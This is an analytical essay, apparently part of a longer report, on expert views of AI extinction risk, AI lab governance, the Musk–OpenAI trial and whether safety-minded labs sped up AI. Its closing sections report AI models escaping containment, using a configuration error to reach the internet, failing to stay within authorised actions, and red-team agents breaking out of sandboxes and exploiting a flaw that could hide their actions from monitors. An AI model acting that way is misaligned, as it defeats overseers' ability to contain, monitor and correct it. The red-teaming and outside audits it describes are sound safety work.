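The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, about whether the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *2022 AI expert survey results* gives the same median for 2022 and mentions a similar survey that found only 2%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those in earlier rounds.

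The apparent doubling since 2023 is probably less dramatic than it looks. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of the question:

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

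Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first. The same oddity appeared in 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that this might just be because different people answered each version and the true median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean for the main question rose by only about two percentage points between 2023 and 2024.

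Wording matters much more when researchers predict dates. In the latest round, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. It is hard to explain why any human job would last another 56 years once machines were better and cheaper at every task, so these answers are best read as rough impressions.

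*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey round, found that 68% of its 2,778 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Only 10% of the people invited answered the survey, and those who did may have been people who already worried about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers. He read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high.

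Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by pointing out that the invitations obscured the topic and offered payment, which should have attracted people with no particular interest in catastrophe. This is a good answer to the worry about who opened the survey, but it doesn't address people who, like Dietterich, dropped out after seeing the questions.

If the people who didn't reply were only half as likely as those who did to give a 10% chance or more, the share among everyone invited would be 0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 25.5%, or about 28%. That is much less striking, but it would still mean that thousands of published researchers saw a substantial chance of catastrophe.

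Selection can have a far larger effect than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a version of the same question from people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before it began was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers were clearly not selected for worry to anything like the same degree.

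The AI Impacts sample is also biased in the other direction, as it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it is drawn. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from the laboratories and universities, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff about explosive growth. Laboratory staff may know more about what is coming, or they may work there because they already believed in explosive growth.

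Skill at building AI doesn't imply skill at forecasting its effects. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* notes that very few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term impact. People who had spent more time on such forecasts gave lower figures in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions that the AI specialists there put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Forecasters with a good record on other questions put it at about 0.4%. Part of the gap between the survey and the tournament comes from the question, because extinction is a narrower outcome than permanent disempowerment.

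Well-known people in the debate disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of over 95% for Yudkowsky, 10–30% for Musk and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. Some of them may mean extinction and others any permanent loss of human power, so the estimates aren't strictly comparable, but the gaps are too large for differing definitions to explain.

Worrying about AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting to slow it down. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% preferred a slower pace and 29% the current one. They agreed much more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to give a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

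Opinion on the pace may have changed since. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The two figures may come from the same poll, and 103 people are too few to establish whether opinion has changed.

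### What the public statements asked for

Researchers have given their views in surveys, and between 2023 and 2026 many also signed public demands. These demands became stricter, then milder again when the AI companies joined in.

The Future of Life Institute organised the first letter in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and wrote his article in *Time* instead.

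That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Legg signed it, as did Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio. The center had invited Musk, but he was not among the signatories when it came out. The statement proposed no policy, so the signatures are good evidence that these people were concerned, but not that they agreed about what to do.

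The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the ban had no end date. Hinton and Bengio signed, but no head of a leading laboratory did. Of all the statements, it came closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for in their book a month earlier.

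In 2026 the word "pace" replaced "pause". A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He asked for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg explainer. Kommersant's *Politico* adds that he feared a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. It also says that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, they might break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude.

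Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. Legg was cautiously interested but did not endorse it.

| Statement | Yudkowsky | Legg | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Refused to sign | No signature found | Signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Unconfirmed | Signed | Invited, but not among the first signatories |
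| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Unconfirmed | No signature found | No signature found |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | No endorsement found | Interested but non-committal | Endorsed |

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both signed the mild letter of 2015, but neither campaigned on the danger until 2023.

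Hinton had spent years looking for learning methods closer to the brain's because he assumed they would make computers better. In early 2023 he began to suspect that computers already had the better method. He estimated that the largest language models had about a trillion connections, roughly a hundredth as many as a human brain, yet contained far more factual knowledge than any person. He inferred that their learning method might store more knowledge in each connection than the brain's does.

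His other reason was that digital minds can share what they learn. A person must explain it in sentences, each carrying perhaps a hundred bits of information. Identical copies of a neural network can each study different material and then combine the changes to their connections, passing on billions or trillions of bits. If 10,000 copies each learn one thing, they can soon all know 10,000 things. Hinton had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He left Google that May, at 75, so he could talk about the danger without considering how this affected the company.

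Bengio had read Stuart Russell's book on the subject and already knew the arguments, but he thought human-level AI was so distant that its benefits would come long before its dangers. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, as many of his colleagues did. Over the following months he was more struck by how well it handled language, which he hadn't expected so soon. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away. He has said that he was reluctant to accept that his life's work might be harmful. Thinking about the future of his children and young grandson made that possibility harder to ignore.

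Both men changed their minds mainly about how soon very capable machines would arrive. Few people understand the technology better, so their change of mind is important evidence for the first of the early advocates' five claims. It is weaker evidence that such machines will have bad goals, because neither man had done much research on that subject before 2023.

Neither man claims to know the odds. Hinton recently told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

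### LeCun's doubts about present methods

LeCun concluded that the same systems would never reach human-level intelligence. He argues that errors must accumulate because a language model predicts each word of an answer from the words before it. If each word has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, then a 100-word answer will be right 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-word answer almost never.

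LeCun also thinks text contains too little information about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes in 16,000 waking hours, roughly 50 times the text used to train a large language model. From this the child has learned that unsupported objects fall and that people can't walk through walls. He wants machines to learn a model of the physical world in a similar way and use it to plan.

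The first argument is sound only if a model can't recover from a mistake. Current models can check their work, run programs and start again. If a model catches 99 of every 100 errors, the error rate in the example falls to 0.01% a word, and the model gets the 1,000-word answer right about 90% of the time. Systems in 2026 do complete long pieces of work, and the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that people are using them to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

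The argument about the physical world is harder to dismiss, and other researchers share LeCun's doubts. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought present methods were enough. Yet 22.3% said that AGI already existed, so the respondents must have had very different ideas of what counts as AGI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the average expert expects slower progress than the heads of AI companies predict.

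But LeCun doesn't think human-level AI is impossible. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues his alternative. If he is right, safety researchers may have more time, and some of their work on language models may prove useless. They would still need to make LeCun's machines safe. He believes designers can build the necessary limits directly into such a machine's objectives, the step that Wiener and Yudkowsky thought so difficult.

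### An ideology that distracts from present harms?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to both the race to build AGI and the campaign to make it safe. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), she and Torres argue that both efforts come from the same ideology. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres trace these movements to eugenics and say that their followers accept harm to living people for the sake of an imagined future utopia.

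They also make the practical argument that nobody can properly test an AGI, because nobody can list everything it should do. An engineer can test a system built for a definite purpose, such as transcribing speech. They therefore want companies to build limited systems and stop trying to build AGI. Karnofsky's preference for tools over agents in 2012 was similar, and so is Yudkowsky's present demand for a halt, though he starts from opposite premises.

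The history is partly right. Yudkowsky's plan in 2000 was to bring about a technological utopia, and effective altruists paid for much of the later research. But Wiener belonged to none of these movements, and we can't tell from an argument's origin whether it is correct. An agent with a long task has the same reason to avoid shutdown whatever its designer believes about the far future.

The most important criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. When the pause letter appeared, Gebru and three colleagues replied that it ignored worker exploitation, data taken without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they trained their systems and holding them accountable for the results.

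The latest AI Impacts survey suggests that researchers who see a risk of extinction do not neglect other concerns. Asked which developments of the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% of respondents chose the spread of false information and 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% chose each of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Only 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

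*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 people who work on AI's risks, found a similar mixture. Asked for their top three concerns out of 24, about 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22% disinformation. All three could be present harms or parts of a catastrophe, so the two camps are less clearly divided than their quarrels suggest.

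Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on the public in experiments, published in 2025, that showed headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. The experiments can't show what happens to research money or legislators' time, which are limited. Gebru's complaint is strongest there, because a foundation that gives $1 million to study superintelligence can't spend that money on helping people denied loans by a faulty algorithm.

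### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Other critics suspect the motives of those giving the warnings. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. It may also hope for rules that would shut out smaller competitors because only large firms could afford to comply. Andrew Ng and LeCun both made this accusation in 2023, after Altman proposed to the Senate that the government license the most capable models.

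Musk, too, may have signed the pause letter out of self-interest. He had registered his own AI company, X.AI, that same month, and it had no model yet. A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have given him time to catch up with OpenAI. That doesn't make his fear insincere, since he had been giving much the same warning for nine years, but we can learn little from his signature.

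The suspicion is a poor explanation for the warnings as a whole. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of those who signed the extinction statement were independent of the industry. Hinton left his job before he spoke out. Only nine of the 272 specialists in the study worked for a company that trains the most advanced models. Several people have also warned against the companies that employed them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Legg on learning from human preferences, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to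 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Employees who stay at the laboratories are harder to judge. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, called that figure absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. The organisers admit that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say.

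Critics have a stronger case when they look at what companies propose. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the remedy that hurts its business least. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing specific, but not the call to prohibit superintelligence. By September 2026 they were making some real sacrifices, and Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of safety concerns. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, still thought the companies were exaggerating how much they needed one another's agreement, because any of them could stop on its own.

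## Did founding laboratories make AI safer or speed up the race?

As Irving says, a company can stop on its own, but only if somebody in it has the power to stop it. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI knew this and tried to keep that power from shareholders. Google never gave DeepMind's founders the independence they wanted. OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit in charge at the start. The nonprofit still has formal control but has given up most of its claim on the profits.

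### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about $650 million, and accepted the founders' two conditions: an independent ethics board and no military use. The board met once, at SpaceX in August 2015. Isaacson writes that Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. According to Musk's chief of staff at the time, Musk left convinced that the Google side would never accept a limit on its power.

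Musk was an awkward choice to oversee DeepMind. He had agreed to Altman's plan for a rival laboratory two months earlier, and Hoffman became one of that laboratory's first donors. Google could reasonably object to future competitors supervising it. A board like this needs members who understand the technology and have no stake in it, but in 2015 hardly anyone who took AGI seriously met both conditions.

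DeepMind's founders then looked for a legal structure that Google couldn't override. In March 2026 the magazine *Colossus* published an excerpt from Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company that describes these attempts, known as Project Mario. Metz and colleagues report that the founders tried to break away in 2017 but stayed after Google responded by raising their pay and giving them and their staff more shares. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks. The founders had considered structures that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

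DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. The company lost £477 million in 2019, the same year its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. If the founders had left, they would have needed another investor to pay for their researchers and computers, and that investor would probably have wanted some control too.

The ban on military use hasn't lasted either. In February 2025 Google revised its published principles to remove a promise not to build AI for weapons. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since reached an agreement to use the Gemini models, which Google DeepMind builds, for "any lawful government purpose".

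Hassabis gained influence another way in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined group. He may now have more say over how Google develops AI than an ethics board would have had. But this safeguard depends on his judgement and on Google's willingness to keep him, a dependence the founders had hoped to avoid.

### What became of OpenAI's nonprofit

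When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of it, and any profits beyond the caps on investors' returns would go to the nonprofit. The caps were meant for the case where OpenAI built AGI and became worth more than any other company in history, and would hardly matter if it became an ordinary successful company.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors never said that a particular danger had prompted the dismissal, so the episode was an imperfect test of whether the board could stop an unsafe project. But the board probably couldn't have stopped one against the wishes of the staff, who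 could have continued the work at Microsoft.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have taken control away from the nonprofit. Former employees and others objected, and OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. OpenAI changed the plan and completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors own the rest.

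The foundation still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can block a release. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when deciding safety questions. These powers are real, but the two boards had nearly all the same members when the change took effect, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

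The caps on investors' returns were removed. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar once investors had reached their caps. It now gets about 26 cents of each dollar, and more only if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Musk and Altman both feared in 2015 that the owners of AGI would collect the benefits, and the change gives up much of the protection against that.

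### A trial that left the question open

Musk sued to undo all this in February 2024, withdrew the case and filed another in August. The court had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's exchanges with Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether the two men later breached it (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk also accused them of enriching themselves unjustly and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the for-profit structure unwound and up to $150 billion paid to a charitable trust.

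At a hearing in February 2025, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it a "stretch" for Musk to claim that he would suffer irreparable harm unless she intervened immediately, according to Fortune (2025), but she thought some of his account was plausible and wanted a jury to hear it. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026.

Both sides had embarrassing evidence to explain. Brockman acknowledged that he had supported the original promise to work free from the need for financial returns, and that his own stake might now be worth close to $30 billion. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty with testimony from former colleagues, including Sutskever. Altman said Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI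 trust on trial*.

Musk repeated his fear that AI could kill everyone during his first two days on the stand. On the third day the judge stopped him, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). She also pointed out that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

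Stuart Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI itself and was paid $5,000 an hour. The judge also barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). He testified about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who become psychotic. He also described a "winner take all" contest in which the first company to build AGI would keep extending its lead, and said the contest itself threatened humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* observes that none of this showed that OpenAI had broken a specific promise.

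The judge's restriction made legal sense, since OpenAI could have broken a promise whether or not AI is dangerous, but it meant that the court hardly examined AI safety.

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for the three claims, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. Musk sent his "bait and switch" message in October 2022, after all three cut-offs. But Altman had sent him the announcement of the new company in March 2019, so it isn't surprising that the jurors thought he could have sued sooner.

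Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He was right that nobody had ruled on his main accusation, that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form. An appeal will be difficult because courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge said plenty of evidence supported the finding on timing.

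### Musk's own laboratory

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, four months after he signed the letter calling for a pause. He planned to make its AI safe by making it curious. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep humanity around because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. This argument is weak because a biologist can find mice fascinating and still kill them, and a very curious machine would have at least as much use for extra resources as any other.

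Musk told the court that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. Axios reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. xAI started as a benefit corporation, a legal form much like that of OpenAI's business now, but CNBC found that it had given up that status by May 2024, within three months of Musk's first lawsuit. It has since merged with SpaceX.

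In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on Musk's social network, X. A day later xAI released a much more capable version, Grok 4, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. Fortune (2025) explains why these reports matter. If a company's tests show that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, the company may need extra safeguards before releasing it. xAI published a report the following month, when people were already using Grok 4. At the launch Musk said he thought such AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

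Grok also made sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Grok on behalf of families and rated its overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and failing moderation. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk at the trial about OpenAI's "safety card", a document that reports a model's tests and limits, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes the same kind of document and calls it a model card.

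The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on the American academic scale, where 4.0 is an A:

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |

The institute ranked the company Musk founded, after nine years of warning about AI, seventh out of nine. Its grades may be harsh because it campaigns against the development of superintelligence, but Musk can hardly dismiss it as an enemy, since he paid for most of its first grants.

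Grok's scandals were failures at the easier part of AI safety. A company that can't reliably stop a chatbot from praising Hitler has given us little reason to trust it with a much more capable system. People who fear extinction might still consider the scandals minor, since none involved a machine escaping human control.

The table also reflects badly on the other three. The companies that the early advocates founded or inspired rank highest, which is some evidence that their founders' concern made a difference. But no company scored above a D+ on existential safety, even though reducing existential risk was supposed to justify founding the top-ranked ones.

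### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors would consider AGI, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. He may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky was by then demanding that companies like OpenAI shut down, but the factual claims are worth checking.

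The argument that people worried about AI sped up the race is easiest to make for DeepMind. Its founders met their first major investor through Yudkowsky and his institute's conference, and Musk and Tallinn both invested partly because they feared what AI might become. Without them, DeepMind might have started later or not at all.

AI would have advanced anyway, because people didn't need to fear or dream of superintelligence to see that neural networks were worth money. Google Brain began in 2011 without any influence from Yudkowsky. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a neural network in an annual contest to identify objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses only 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. That December, Google, Microsoft,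 Baidu and DeepMind bid for the three men's tiny company. Google won with $44 million, many times what Thiel's firm had first invested in DeepMind.

DeepMind probably hastened AGI in less direct ways. It made AGI a respectable goal among researchers and showed what learning by trial and error could do. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match drew an enormous audience in China, and the next year the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Other causes contributed to that plan, but few demonstrations have done more to persuade governments that AI mattered.

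OpenAI is a harder case. Musk paid for it mainly because he feared DeepMind and Google, so its founding is strongly linked to the warnings. But the most important idea behind its language models, the transformer, came from Google. Eight researchers there published this neural network, which can process all the words of a passage together, in June 2017. OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later.

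OpenAI's main contribution was to bet on larger language models. Its researchers showed in 2020 that these models improved predictably as they grew, and used this finding to build GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Google had the computers to do the same and announced an impressive chatbot in January 2020, but did not release it to the public, partly because it worried about its reputation. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google rushed out a competitor in about four months and merged its two AI laboratories a month later.

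OpenAI's clearest effect was on when companies released AI systems and how hard they competed. Google would probably have reached similar models without OpenAI, but its dominant position and profitable search engine gave it good reasons to go slowly. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, but not one of ten years, because computing power was getting cheaper and too many other people could have tried the same thing.

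In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for founding OpenAI, because it had destroyed a budding spirit of cooperation and turned AI safety into a contest over who would own the AI. He has a point about the timing, since OpenAI launched less than a year after researchers from many laboratories had met in Puerto Rico, when Hassabis still hoped for one careful project. But that project would have belonged to Google, which then spent years refusing DeepMind independent oversight. Musk's distrust of Google was therefore reasonable, even if founding OpenAI made things worse.

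People who distrusted OpenAI's leaders then founded Anthropic, and Musk, who distrusted them for other reasons, founded xAI. The founders of each could argue that earlier laboratories were not careful enough. But neither new laboratory persuaded an existing one to leave the race, so the number of competitors grew.

### When is a head start worth it?

The founders reply that AGI is coming whatever they do, and that if they stayed away, less careful people would take their place. They argue that cautious people should be among those building it because they can then study dangers that appear only in the most capable systems, set an example for rivals, and speak to governments with some authority.

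Whether this justifies founding another laboratory depends on what the laboratory changes. Let *p* be the chance that it builds AGI first, and *b* the amount by which its care would then reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it also brings AGI forward by *d* years, that each lost year of preparation adds *r* to the risk, and that its rivals' haste adds *h* if one of them wins. Founding it reduces the overall risk if

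*pb > dr + (1 − p)h*

Suppose a new laboratory has a one-in-four chance of being first, and would cut the risk from 20% to 10% if it were. That lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. If founding it also brings AGI forward by two years, and each year adds 1 point of risk, the net reduction is half a point. But if it also makes the other laboratories careless enough to add 1 point to their risk, the overall risk rises by 0.75 points, and the world would be slightly safer without the new laboratory.

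These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the sum shows that the argument needs much more than good intentions. The claim that "it's coming anyway" implies that *d* is close to zero. If Altman's boast about acceleration is true, *d* must be larger than that. A laboratory's leaders can't comfortably claim both that they changed the course of AI and that it would have followed the same course without them.

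Safety research is the best evidence for *b*. Laboratory staff, including Legg, developed the method of learning from human preferences, and outsiders would have struggled to try it on large language models in 2020 because they had none to work with. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers identified millions of patterns inside one of its commercial models that correspond to recognisable ideas. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's replies turned to the bridge in nearly every conversation and even described the model as the bridge itself. This was an advance in interpreting neural networks, but it is still far from detecting a hidden goal reliably.

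The same research can also speed up the race. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The technique was meant to make AI do what people want, but it also made AI much easier to sell. Christiano, who helped invent it, argued the following year that it had made little difference to the pace, because companies could get nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers. His argument is plausible for the technique by itself, but ChatGPT, which started the rush, did depend on it.

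Outsiders can also do this work more easily now that companies such as Meta publish models that anyone can download and examine. These models lag behind the best ones, so researchers who use them will encounter new dangers later than the laboratories do. Still, the claim that safety researchers must work for a frontier company is weaker today than it was in 2020.

Laboratories haven't always supported the research they promised. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Leike to work on controlling superintelligence, and pledged it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its 20%.

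Promises to outsiders have weakened too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarises the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies had relaxed important commitments while their models became more powerful. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. The reply could fail in just this way, with cautious people joining the race to influence it and then finding that they can't be very cautious unless they are ahead.

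### The pauses of 2026

The most serious test of the founders' reply came when OpenAI stopped some of its own training. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped the environment meant to contain it. The two-week pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

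A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their closed environments, so that its engineers could find the weaknesses first. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up to move between systems and reach the live internet. The company repaired the faults, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that no agent could easily have reached the internet without its monitors detecting it.

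OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, said that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This may be the most costly of the three decisions, because lost sales are harder to make up than a few lost days of training.

These pauses were real sacrifices, and no leading laboratory had stopped in 2023 when thousands of people asked. They also did some good, since OpenAI found and fixed faults it hadn't known about. But they were short. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that lasts until someone solves alignment, and eleven days is far too little for that, though it is enough to repair a security system.

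The pauses are only modest evidence that founding OpenAI made the world safer. Its agents had already broken into other organisations' computers, so even executives who didn't care about extinction would have had reason to worry about lawsuits and angry customers. A less safety-minded company might have paused for the same reasons. But it might also have hidden the problem for longer, so OpenAI deserves some credit for telling more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

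Earlier in the year, OpenAI also allowed METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that evaluate AI risks, to examine its internal safeguards. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

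## How have the warnings compared with events?

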